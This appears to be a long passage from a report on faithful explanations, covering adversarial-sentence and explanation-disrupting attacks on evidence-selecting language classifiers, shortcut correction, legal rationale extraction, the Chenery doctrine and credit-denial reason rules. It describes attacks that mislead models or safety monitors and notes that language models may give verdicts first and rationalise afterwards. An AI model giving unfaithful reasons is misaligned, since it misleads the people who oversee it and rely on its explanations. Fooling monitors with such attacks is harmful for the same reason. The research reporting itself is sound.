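The classifiers in the last row lost slightly less when they moved to new sources. Their score fell by 1.9 points between SST-2 and IMDB, compared with 3.2 points for ordinary training. But they scored lower both before and after the move, so the smaller drop is little use to someone who wants accurate verdicts. They may score lower because the marked words leave out context that the classifier needs. For SST-2, Ferreira and colleagues also obtained the marks with a heuristic, which may have missed some relevant words.

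The small gain in the second row must have had some other cause. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that the mild penalty mostly prevented the occasional training run that did badly on new sources. They found no correlation between how well a classifier's explanations matched the marks and its accuracy on new sources.

### Models that select their evidence first

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. One part of the model selects some words or sentences, and a second part reads only that selection and gives the verdict. An attacker's sentence should therefore do no harm as long as the first part ignores it.

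Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this idea by adding a sentence to each text without changing the right answer. Random words and unrelated sentences from Wikipedia typically lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points. Sentences written to resemble the task lowered scores the most. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a positive review of a beer's appearance, and a sentence about a "Champ Bowl 40" in Chicago to a passage about the location of Super Bowl 50.

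The researchers compared an ordinary model with two that select evidence, VIB and SPECTRA. Each cell shows the score before and after the strongest attack, averaged over insertions at the start and end of the text. The scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | Ordinary model | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
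| MultiRC (answering questions) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (answering questions) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

On four of the five tasks, the attack lowered scores less for the models that select evidence than for the ordinary model, so Chen and colleagues conclude that selecting evidence made models more robust. But the evidence-selecting models often started with lower scores. After the attack, both were well ahead of the ordinary model only on beer reviews. VIB was also ahead on FEVER, but the ordinary model still had the best score on SQuAD and hotel reviews.

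The hotel models judged cleanliness, so the attack added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to the reviews. VIB selected the adjective in the added sentence 98.5% of the time. It had learned which words matter when judging cleanliness, but not that they have to describe the hotel. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the added sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first.

### Teaching a model to select what people select

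For three of the tasks, Chen and colleagues also trained VIB to select the sentences marked as the right evidence. This improved its scores on normal text but not under attack. On SQuAD, its score rose from 77.1 to 86.5 on normal text and stayed at 56.5 under attack. On FEVER, its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 90.2% on normal text but fell from 82.6% to 81.4% under attack.

The FEVER results show why. The researchers put the added sentence at the start of each passage and sorted the cases by what the model selected.

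| What VIB selected | Share of cases, no marks in training | Accuracy | Share of cases, trained on marks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The marked evidence but not the added sentence | 32% | 91.1% | 11% | 92.4% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% | 77% | 85.5% |
| The added sentence but not the marked evidence | 22% | 73.6% | 12% | 74.1% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% | under 1% | 68.0% |

Training on the marked evidence raised the share of cases in which the model selected the right evidence to 88%, instead of 66%. But the model also selected the added sentence in 89% of cases instead of 56%. The added sentences resembled the claim, as marked evidence often does, so the model may have learned to select anything that looked relevant.

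This table comes close to the comparison missing from the study of seven judges, because it separates cases within one model by explanation quality. Both versions were about 18 points more accurate when they selected only the right evidence than when they selected only the attacker's sentence. Some of that difference may be due to easier cases. But the attacker's sentence can directly mislead the second part of the model only if that part reads it, so the selection very probably caused some of the difference.

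In this comparison, a test of explanations that counts how much of the marked evidence a model finds would favour the version trained on the marks. But to predict how the model will do under attack, a developer also needs to know what else it selects.

Chen and colleagues therefore added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and penalised the model for selecting them. On FEVER, accuracy under attack rose to 87.0% for the version without marks and 86.1% for the version with them. Both versions now selected the right evidence without the attack sentence in about 65% of cases. Learning to ignore unrelated sentences thus also helped against sentences written to mislead.

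### Attacks that change the evidence and leave the verdict alone

An attacker might also target the explanation. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for short strings of words that would change the evidence a model selected without changing its verdict. They tested five models on five datasets.

In one example, adding the string "yet coincidentally first as given" to a beer review left a model's verdict correct but made the model select the wrong words as its explanation. When the attack affected the explanation for a beer review, one model selected punctuation or other meaningless text 57% of the time.

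If this happened to a safety monitor, an engineer might dismiss a correct flag because the evidence made no sense. But the attack is demanding. The researchers inserted up to 25 words or word fragments in five places, and needed access to the model's internals to choose them. The strings also worked on other models, but less well.

Models trained on human marks selected better evidence before the attack, but the attack still pushed them towards meaningless words. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which trains a model on altered cases to make its verdicts more stable. This did not make the model's explanations much more stable, and one version's explanations became easier to disrupt. They tested adversarial training with only one type of model on two datasets, so it may work better elsewhere.

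Verdicts and explanations therefore need separate robustness tests. Yuankai Zhang and colleagues looked only at cases where the verdict stayed the same, which would count as successes in a test of accuracy alone.

### Correcting a shortcut with counterexamples

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can show the classifier cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Zhang, Ren and colleagues did this in *Stable but Wrong* (2026) with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. During part of the training, they added a faint 4 × 4 marker to the corner of every picture of a car. The labels were all correct, but the classifier learned to associate the marker with cars.

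To measure this, they added the marker to 9,000 test pictures of other things and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. They call this rate shortcut sensitivity. It was 33.5% for the classifier that had seen the marker and 1.2% for an earlier version that had not. On cars without the marker, the classifier that had seen it was only 48.3% accurate.

The researchers then continued training with a few extra pictures. About half were correctly labeled pictures of other objects with the marker, and the rest showed cars without it. A control group of classifiers received the same pictures without any markers.

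| Extra pictures | Sensitivity after counterexamples | Sensitivity after the same pictures without markers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

With 50 pictures, the counterexamples cut sensitivity from 0.335 to about 0.101, while the control pictures cut it only to 0.248. The counterexamples did better in all five training runs. Adding more of them helped, but adding more control pictures did not. The comparison with the control is good evidence that the classifier needed pictures of the marker on other objects, and that further training alone would not have been enough.

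Accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5% after the classifier trained on the 50 counterexamples. The cause of this improvement is less clear, because the extra pictures included cars without the marker, which may have helped by themselves. In each round, the classifier also trained on 5,000 pictures besides the new ones. The same corrections did not noticeably harm classifiers that had never learned the shortcut.

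In a second experiment with a similar result, a program searching for the best region in an artificial landscape had settled on the wrong one. Adding ten true observations from random places corrected the error in none of 19 runs, while adding five from near the better region corrected it in all 19.

Neither experiment tests how to find an unknown error. Zhipeng Zhang and colleagues added the marker themselves and knew which two regions to compare. As with probes, tests that keep the shortcut in place will not reveal it.

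### Lawyers and the evidence behind court verdicts

A grey square or a marker is obviously irrelevant, but the right evidence in a legal case is harder to identify. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It reached an F1 score of 0.77. They used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages behind its verdicts, but had not trained it to use particular evidence.

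A lawyer, Expert B, read only the extracted passages from ten cases about the right to a fair trial or to private and family life. She or he judged whether the passages supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been one. ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

Many of the passages were barely readable. In a case about a flat in Moscow, ISR extracted fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on" and "000 . 8 . on 28", which run across paragraph numbers. Another lawyer, Expert A, had marked whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which kept the order of events clear. Expert A's evidence was also shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens versus 5,183), and it was sufficient far more often.

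MaRC nevertheless did well on automatic tests of faithfulness. On a test of how much confidence the classifier keeps when given only the extracted passages, MaRC scored 0.61, compared with 0.25 for passages chosen at random. It also scored best on a test of how much confidence the classifier loses when the passages are removed. These results may mean that the classifier reached its verdicts from scraps of text with no legal meaning. But MaRC was likely to do well on both tests, because it is designed to choose passages that preserve the verdict when present and change it when absent. ISR scored only 0.28 on the first test, but scored higher than MaRC on a third. The bad explanations may therefore be partly due to the extraction methods.

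Using language models in place of Expert B did not solve the problem. The best of three models had only fair agreement with Expert B about whether the evidence was sufficient (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The confidence interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.71, because there were so few cases.

### Which expert's evidence?

The lawyers disagreed with the extraction methods, as the paper's title indicates, and they also had to resolve disagreements among themselves. Four of them worked through twelve trial cases in four rounds before settling on guidelines. Among other things, they had to define more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Only Expert B made the final judgments, so nobody knows how often a second lawyer would have agreed.

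Expert A knew which right was at issue and that the Court had found a violation, and the task was to find facts that supported that outcome. A lawyer who did not know the outcome might have marked different passages.

Even the verdicts used to train such classifiers can be wrong. Namazov and colleagues checked an older dataset and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as having no violation belonged in that group. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the Court had never ruled on whether there was a violation.

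These problems matter for explanation-guided learning because the alignment penalty treats the marks as correct. Suppose two lawyers agree that a trial was unfair, but one marks a long delay and the other marks the lack of a defence lawyer. Either fact might be enough to make the trial unfair, but if a developer trains the classifier on the first lawyer's marks, the penalty will discourage it from using the second lawyer's reason.

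When experts disagree about which evidence matters, developers can penalise a classifier only for relying on inputs that all the experts consider irrelevant. Ross and colleagues' loss already allows this, because people mark the irrelevant inputs and the rest carry no penalty. The two lawyers could leave both facts unmarked and still agree that paragraph numbers have no bearing on a fair trial. A developer could then renumber the paragraphs and check whether any verdicts change. The classifier could still learn a shortcut from the passages the lawyers disagree about.

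## When courts excuse a wrong reason and when they do not

When an American court reviews a decision that was right for a wrong reason, its response depends on who made the decision. If a lower court made it, an appeals court will usually affirm it, which leaves the result in place. If a government agency makes the same mistake, a court will usually set its order aside, even when the agency could have given a good reason. Both rules appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

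### The managers who bought shares

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. In 1935, Congress also gave it power over holding companies that owned gas, water and electricity businesses. When one of these companies proposed to reorganise, the SEC had to judge whether the plan was "fair and equitable" and whether it would harm investors or the public. The SEC was acting as a monitor. Its order was the verdict, and its published opinion was the explanation.

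C. T. Chenery and the other managers of Federal Water Service Corporation controlled it through a special class of shares. Their first three reorganisation plans gave those shares a stake in the new company, which the SEC would not accept. The fourth plan, from 1940, cancelled the special shares and gave about 95% of the new company to the preferred shareholders.

While the SEC was considering the plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares on the open market. They admitted they wanted to protect their interests in the company. They paid about $328,000 for the shares, and the fourth plan would have converted them into new shares with a book value of about $1,162,000.

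The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. But it decided that they owed shareholders the duties of a trustee, which barred them from trading in the company's shares during the reorganisation. It said it was only applying principles of equity, a body of judge-made law that covers trusts. It approved the plan in 1941 on condition that the managers give up their preferred shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. Other owners of preferred shares would receive shares in the new company.

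When the managers' challenge reached the Supreme Court, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the SEC had misread the law. Two of the cases the SEC cited were about trustees who held property for other people, and another was about a scheme to defraud creditors. Courts had never barred managers from buying their own company's shares just because they were managers.

The SEC's lawyers then made a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and have powers no other shareholder has, so their trading can be harmful even if each purchase is fair. They said the SEC knew this from long experience with reorganisations. The Court agreed that the SEC had the power to act on such grounds, but sent the case back because the SEC had not relied on them when it made the order.

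### Who can supply the missing reason

Frankfurter explained why the Court would not adopt the lawyers' argument. When a lower court gives the wrong legal reason, an appeals court can supply the right one. Sending the case back would be wasteful, because the lower court would only reinstate its decision. But if the result depends on a fact that only a jury can decide, and no jury has, the appeals court can't decide it instead.

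He compared the SEC's discretion to the jury's role. Congress had asked the SEC to judge what was fair to investors, so judges who upheld the order because they themselves thought it was fair would be exercising a power that Congress had given to the SEC.

| What the result depends on | Who decides it | Can an appeals court supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a legal rule | Any court | Yes |
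| A fact reserved for a jury that has not decided it | The jury | No |
| A policy judgment that the agency has not made | The agency | No |

The rule is therefore more about authority than accuracy, so judges may have to send an agency's result back even when they are fairly sure it is sensible.

Three justices dissented. Hugo Black thought the SEC had explained itself clearly enough and that the Court was only making it "use more words". He pointed out that the SEC could now change the form of its decision to satisfy the Court.

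### The same result with new reasons

Black was right about what would happen. After the reorganisation, the new company asked the SEC to give the managers the same shares as everyone else. The SEC refused in 1945, this time relying on the 1935 law and its own experience. Its argument had three steps:

- Managers influence dividends, accounts and what investors hear about the company. In a reorganisation, they also write the plan and can amend it at any time.
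- Managers who are buying shares benefit from a low price, so they have a reason to use these powers to make other people sell cheaply.
- It is practically impossible to prove that they did not do so, which means that their good faith makes no difference.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947, saying that its earlier decision had rejected only the SEC's reasons and left the result open. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote the opinion, and this time Frankfurter was among the dissenters.

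Frankfurter joined a dissent by Robert Jackson, who complained that the order, the evidence and the legislation had not changed. Jackson also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that the majority itself said the SEC had never faced.

His complaint raises the question of whether the SEC's stated reasons were faithful to how it made the decision. The SEC may have reconsidered the case and found that the better argument led to the same result. Or it may have decided to keep the result and then looked for reasons a court would accept, much as a language model can give a verdict first and find reasons for it afterwards. The *Chenery* rule requires an agency to adopt a valid reason, but compliance does not show that the reason produced the decision.

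Even so, the new reasons could matter in later cases. The SEC's first opinion treated any purchase by managers during a reorganisation as a breach of duty. Its second opinion was about a programme of purchases that created a conflict of interest, and it noted that incidental purchases might deserve different treatment. A manager who had bought a few shares for an unrelated reason would have had a better defence under the second opinion. But the SEC declined to turn its reasoning into a general rule, and Jackson objected that managers still could not know in advance which purchases the SEC would penalise.

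### The tipsy coachman

Florida's courts call their version of the rule for lower courts the "tipsy coachman" doctrine. The name comes from a verse that the Georgia Supreme Court quoted in 1879, about a man who acts rightly but argues badly: "The coachman was tipsy, the chariot drove home".

According to Herb and Kanoff's *The Butler Tetralogy*, an appeals court can affirm a right result on any legal ground that the trial record supports. The side that won at trial can defend the result with an argument it did not make there. But the court cannot use this doctrine to reverse a decision. It may also be unable to affirm on a new ground if doing so would be unfair to the losing side, or if the trial court failed to exercise its discretion or make a necessary ruling.

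The main justification is efficiency. Herb and Kanoff argue that faulty reasoning does the parties no harm if the record supports the result. That is reasonable for the parties, but an uncorrected mistake may harm people in later cases. An appeals court can correct it in a written opinion. But Florida's appeals courts can also affirm without one, and Herb and Kanoff wonder whether they will do this more often in tipsy coachman cases.

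Their main example, *Butler v. Yusem*, shows how an appeals court can go wrong when it replaces a trial court's reason with its own. Butler sued Yusem for fraudulent and negligent misrepresentation over a failed business partnership. The trial court rejected both claims because Butler had not shown "due diligence". This was a mistake, because due diligence was a defence that Yusem had to raise, and he had not raised it.

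An appeals court affirmed anyway in 2007. It said the trial court had really meant that Butler was not justified in relying on what Yusem told him. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed with this reading and told the appeals court to check whether the new ground could support the result on each claim. The appeals court affirmed again without examining the claims separately.

In 2010, the Florida Supreme Court overturned that decision too, because the appeals court had for the second time affirmed the result on a ground that did not support it. Fraudulent misrepresentation does not require justified reliance, so the lack of it could not defeat Butler's fraud claim. Negligent misrepresentation does require it, but the trial court's findings did not show that Butler had failed to prove negligent misrepresentation.

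In another Florida case, an appeals court refused to use the doctrine. A trial court had ended a father's parental rights because he had not complied with a plan that included treatment, a parenting course and stable housing. The law required twelve months of failure to comply, counted in this case from when the child entered state care. The child entered care in June 2016, and in April 2017 the child welfare department asked the court to end the father's rights. On appeal, the department admitted that it had filed too early.

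It asked the appeals court to affirm on another ground, that the father had materially breached the plan. The trial court had held a three-day hearing but had made no findings about a material breach. The appeals court would not make those findings itself, and it reversed the order.

This refusal follows the same logic as *Chenery*. The missing step was a judgment about evidence, which belonged to the trial court. The rules for courts and agencies therefore share a principle, which is that a reviewing court can supply the law but not a judgment that someone else has to make. Agencies lose more often under this principle because Congress gives them so many such judgments.

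### Arguments for and against holding agencies to their reasons

*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) argues that the rule rests on the Constitution as well as on distrust of agencies' lawyers. In Stack's view, the Constitution lets Congress give an agency power only if the agency has to state its grounds for using it. Holding the agency to those grounds ensures that politically accountable officials have adopted them, not just the lawyers defending the agency in court. It also makes giving reasons a regular practice, which should make decisions more consistent and rational.

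The argument from accountability holds even if the lawyers' reason is excellent. When the SEC's lawyers told the Supreme Court that trading by managers was dangerous, the commissioners had not yet made that judgment in the case. If the judgment turned out to be bad policy, the public could not fairly hold the commissioners responsible for it.

The argument from regular reasoning is a prediction that an agency will take more care with its reasons at the start if it can't repair them later. The SEC's second opinion was certainly more thorough than its first, but a single case is weak evidence that the rule makes agencies in general reason better.

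*Chenery Unmasked*, a 2012 law review article, argues that a flat ban on later reasons is too rigid. On this view, judges invented the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts, and the Constitution does not require it. Because later reasons are sometimes sensible, judges have "cheated" on the rule, which makes the law confusing. The article recommends that courts openly decide case by case when to accept a later reason.

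*Chenery Unmasked* also quotes Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, who said that if she could relax one part of the law on agencies' reasoning, it would be this ban, because it excludes even a winning explanation that everyone knows the agency would be happy to accept. Thomas Merrill, a law professor, also criticised the rule at an event described in the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery*, saying that limiting agencies' defences leads courts to reverse agency decisions and send them back more often. At the same event, Professor Ron Levin defended the rule as a limit on agencies' power.

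Refusing to excuse a wrong reason can cause long delays. In *Chenery*, about six years passed between the SEC's first order and the Court's final decision, and the managers ended up with the same result.

Wald's example is persuasive when everyone actually knows what the agency would say. But the agency's lawyers have a strong incentive to present their case as one of these, and judges may find it hard to tell whether it is. It would help to know how often agencies change their result after a court sends a case back. If they seldom do, the rule mostly causes delay, but if they often do, judges who accepted the lawyers' reasons would be upholding many decisions that the agencies would have abandoned.

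### Would the agency have decided the same way?

In April 2025, the Supreme Court addressed a conflict between *Chenery* and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires judges to take account of whether an agency's error was prejudicial. Courts usually overlook harmless errors in ordinary lawsuits. If they also overlooked an agency's error whenever the agency would have reached the same result anyway, little would remain of *Chenery*.

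The U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* concerned flavoured e-cigarette liquids. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told manufacturers that their marketing plans would be "critical" to its decisions. It then rejected applications without considering the plans, reasoning that marketing restrictions could not save an otherwise inadequate application. A lower court found this change of position unlawful, and the FDA did not dispute that finding in the Supreme Court.

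Instead, the FDA argued that the error was harmless because it had later reviewed very similar plans from other manufacturers and rejected those applications too. This comparison resembles the cue tests on LLM judges, but it was less controlled because the later applications came from other companies and the agency may have wanted to be consistent with its earlier denials.

The justices unanimously sent the case back without deciding whether the error was harmless. They rejected the lower court's view that judges can excuse an error only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. For example, they said a court need not send a case back over one bad finding among many sound ones if the bad one clearly made no difference.

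But they also doubted the FDA's broader position, quoting Judge Henry Friendly's view that courts should generally send a case back even when there is a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by another route. They did not decide how certain a court must be before it can excuse an error.

Nicholas Bagley, writing on the blog Notice & Comment, credited the Court with recognising the problem. Its main decision on harmless agency errors, in 2009, had not cited *Chenery*, and a strict application of *Chenery* in 2023 had not mentioned harmless error.

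### When the missing reason is purely legal

Another challenge to *Chenery* comes from *Loper Bright*. In that 2024 decision, the Supreme Court told judges to determine the best meaning of a statute themselves rather than continue deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous one. If an agency's rule simply follows the best interpretation, judges can uphold it on that ground without taking over a policy choice. Frankfurter's reason for treating agencies differently then seems not to apply.

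The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this possibility in July 2026 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Environmental groups had challenged a 2020 rule about when changes to a large source of air pollution require a permit. They argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had based the rule on its power to interpret an ambiguous law, so judges could not uphold the rule as the best reading of that law.

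The judges said there was reason to think that *Chenery* no longer covers purely legal questions, but they did not decide the point. At the time, the EPA had also called its interpretation the best one, and the judges thought the agency would clearly have adopted the rule on that ground alone. So when an agency gives two reasons, a bad one does not always defeat its decision.

*Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, lists other judges who have raised the same question. One of them concluded that *Chenery* does not limit the arguments a court can consider about a statute's meaning. But the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied the strict rule in a case filed in 2024 and called the Supreme Court's position "extremely clear".

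The basic rule still applies to policy judgments. In the *Summer 2026 Update* to their casebook, Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) list *Wages* as the latest major Supreme Court case on whether an agency's decision was arbitrary.

### Reasons that the agency did not really have

An agency can also give a reason that might satisfy a court but did not lead to its decision. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

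In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that adding the question violated neither the Constitution's census clause nor the Census Act, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case. But the evidence did not match Ross's explanation. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman that Census Citizenship Question Was Added* quotes the Court as saying that the Commerce Department had gone "to great lengths to elicit the request" from the Justice Department or any other willing agency.

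The justices voted five to four to send the decision back. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies must give "genuine justifications", as The Texas Tribune reported, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose of requiring reasons.

Ross's explanation was unfaithful, whereas the SEC in 1941 had apparently relied on the reason it gave, a mistaken reading of equity law. The *Chenery* rule alone would not have exposed the problem with the census decision, because Ross had given his reason at the time and the Court could have judged the decision on that basis. Internal documents were needed to show that the reason was contrived.

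As in *Chenery*, the ruling left the government free to try again with a better reason. But SCOTUSblog noted that the government had said it needed to finalise the questionnaire within days. The census went ahead without the question.

Justice Samuel Alito thought judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

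The majority's approach also has limits, as the e-cigarette case shows. The FDA had publicly said it would consider several kinds of evidence, but an internal memo from July 2021 described the lack of a randomised trial or a long-term study of users as a "fatal flaw" that would probably lead to rejection. The manufacturers suspected that the FDA had secretly applied this stricter test, and pointed out that it had rejected every application for flavoured products until well after it rejected theirs.

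The FDA said the memo had played no role. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this, partly because the FDA had said in a later memo, which it soon withdrew, that it would consider other evidence. The justices would have needed a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" to look beyond the FDA's account. Courts therefore presume at first that an agency's explanation is faithful. Judges usually have only the documents, whereas researchers can test an AI model's explanation by running the model again with one feature changed.

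Lawmakers and courts can also make contrived reasons harder to use by limiting which reasons count. *Trump v. Cook*, a 2026 decision excerpted in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026), concerned President Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the board of governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, over alleged mortgage fraud. The law allows removal only "for cause", and the government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough.

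The Supreme Court disagreed. It said the cause must be substantial, because otherwise almost any past mistake could become a "ready pretext" for removing a governor. Cook stayed in office during the lawsuit because she had not received proper notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. The justices did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would be sufficient cause.

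## Reasons that companies must give for automated decisions

Lenders, credit agencies and online platforms make millions of decisions with computer programs, and some laws require them to explain those decisions to the people affected. American credit law and European data protection law both require the explanation to name what the company's system actually used. The European Union's rules for online platforms, as written, require more, but the public record often shows little more than that a platform stated a reason. None of these laws guarantees that someone who acts on the explanation will get a different decision next time, and a 2026 experiment with explanations written by AI models suggests that many people would not.

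### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also requires lenders to give customers specific reasons for refusing credit, closing an account or worsening its terms. Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that rejected applicants could correct mistakes or improve their credit.

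The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

The rule requires the stated reasons to be faithful, meaning they must be the ones that produced the decision. If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of her car, the lender has to tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to show her that people with old cars repay less often. Under a similar rule, a monitor that flagged a transcript because of the word "password" would have to give that word as its reason. Citing the stolen customer list instead would break the rule, even though the monitor's account of the theft is correct.

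The commentary applies the same principle to several kinds of decision:

- If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the record that this person actually reviewed.
- If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.
- If an application was incomplete but the lender had enough information to refuse it anyway, the lender can't give incompleteness as the reason.
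- If the lender uses a scoring system followed by a human review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

The last rule ensures that the stated reasons match the decision, but it can leave an applicant unprepared. Someone who fails the scoring stage will not be told about a problem that the human reviewer would have found, so she may improve her score and then fail at the next stage.

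Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. They can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". They must disclose the principal reasons, but the CFPB considers a list of more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

### Choosing the main reasons from a score

Even a simple points system can allow more than one faithful answer. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the main reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for applicants who just passed or for all applicants. The table shows an invented example with a pass mark of 95.

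| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 28 | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| Age of car | 15 | 20 | 5 | 22 | 7 |
| Total | 65 | 98 | 33 | 127 | 62 |

The first method lists length of residence as the top reason, while the second lists payment history. Both factors lowered the score, so neither answer is false, but each would lead the applicant to focus on a different factor.

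Acting on the top reason may not be enough either. If she stays at her address until she earns 28 points for it, her total will be 83, and the lender will refuse her again.

### The circulars on complex models

With a points system, a lender can easily see how much each input contributed to an applicant's score because the points are added together. In a machine learning model, the effect of one input can depend on many others, so a lender may not know why the model rejected an applicant.

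The CFPB addressed this in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer law. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), said that the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses. A lender could not use a complex algorithm if that prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own methods was no defence.

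In a footnote, the CFPB pointed out that when software explains a model's decisions after the fact, its explanations only approximate the model. Lenders therefore had to be able to check the explanations' accuracy, which might be impossible for some models. A lender could partly check an explanation by changing the factor named in the notice and scoring the application again, as researchers do with cues in tests of LLM judges.

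The second circular came out in September 2023, and the CFPB (2024) later published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Under it, lenders could use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but they could not tick the nearest box if the real reason was missing from the list.

Suppose an algorithm rejects a loan applicant because of her profession. The CFPB said that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender thought her profession mattered as a sign of future earnings. That reason might be true, and most readers would find it plausible, but the algorithm did not use it.

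Vague reasons could also break the rules. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods. In a 2008 lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used pawn shops and night clubs.

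### Are the circulars still in force?

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025, including both circulars, which appear on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the decision is not necessarily final, because the CFPB was still reviewing the documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the withdrawal notice does not dispute anything the documents said. The CFPB's main stated reason was its new policy of not issuing guidance.

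Lenders still may not invent reasons now that the CFPB's circulars have been withdrawn. The circulars created no legal duties of their own, since the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the rule against ticking the closest box is in an appendix to the regulation. But lenders and courts can no longer rely on the CFPB's explicit answer about opaque models, its warning about approximate explanations or its examples. A lender could now more easily argue that "insufficient projected income" is close enough, though the wording of the regulation would still be against it.

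Regulation B itself changed in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes:

- The regulation no longer covers practices that are neutral on their face but have a discriminatory effect.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower.
- Lenders face new limits on credit programmes for particular groups.

The duty to give reasons is not on the list, and the commentary still requires lenders to describe the factors they actually used.

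*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), an article in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that the CFPB issued a new "Circular 2026-03" on May 5, 2026. This would restore the bureau's position on complex algorithms. But the description closely matches Circular 2022-03, including the point about "uninterpretable" models, and the two numbers differ by one digit. A third circular in four months would also be surprising from an agency that had stopped issuing guidance. Liput's article seems to be the only account of the new circular, so lenders should not rely on the circular without finding the original.

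### A good credit score and a refusal

The main European ruling on explanations for automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

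The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough.

The company had given CK a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". That could be true and still explain very little, because someone whose age and address count equally doesn't know which of them lowered her score, or by how much. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The company told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then took the city to court.

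The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK was false. That information, including her score, showed that her credit was very good, yet the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court feared that the right to an explanation would be meaningless if companies could satisfy it with incorrect information.

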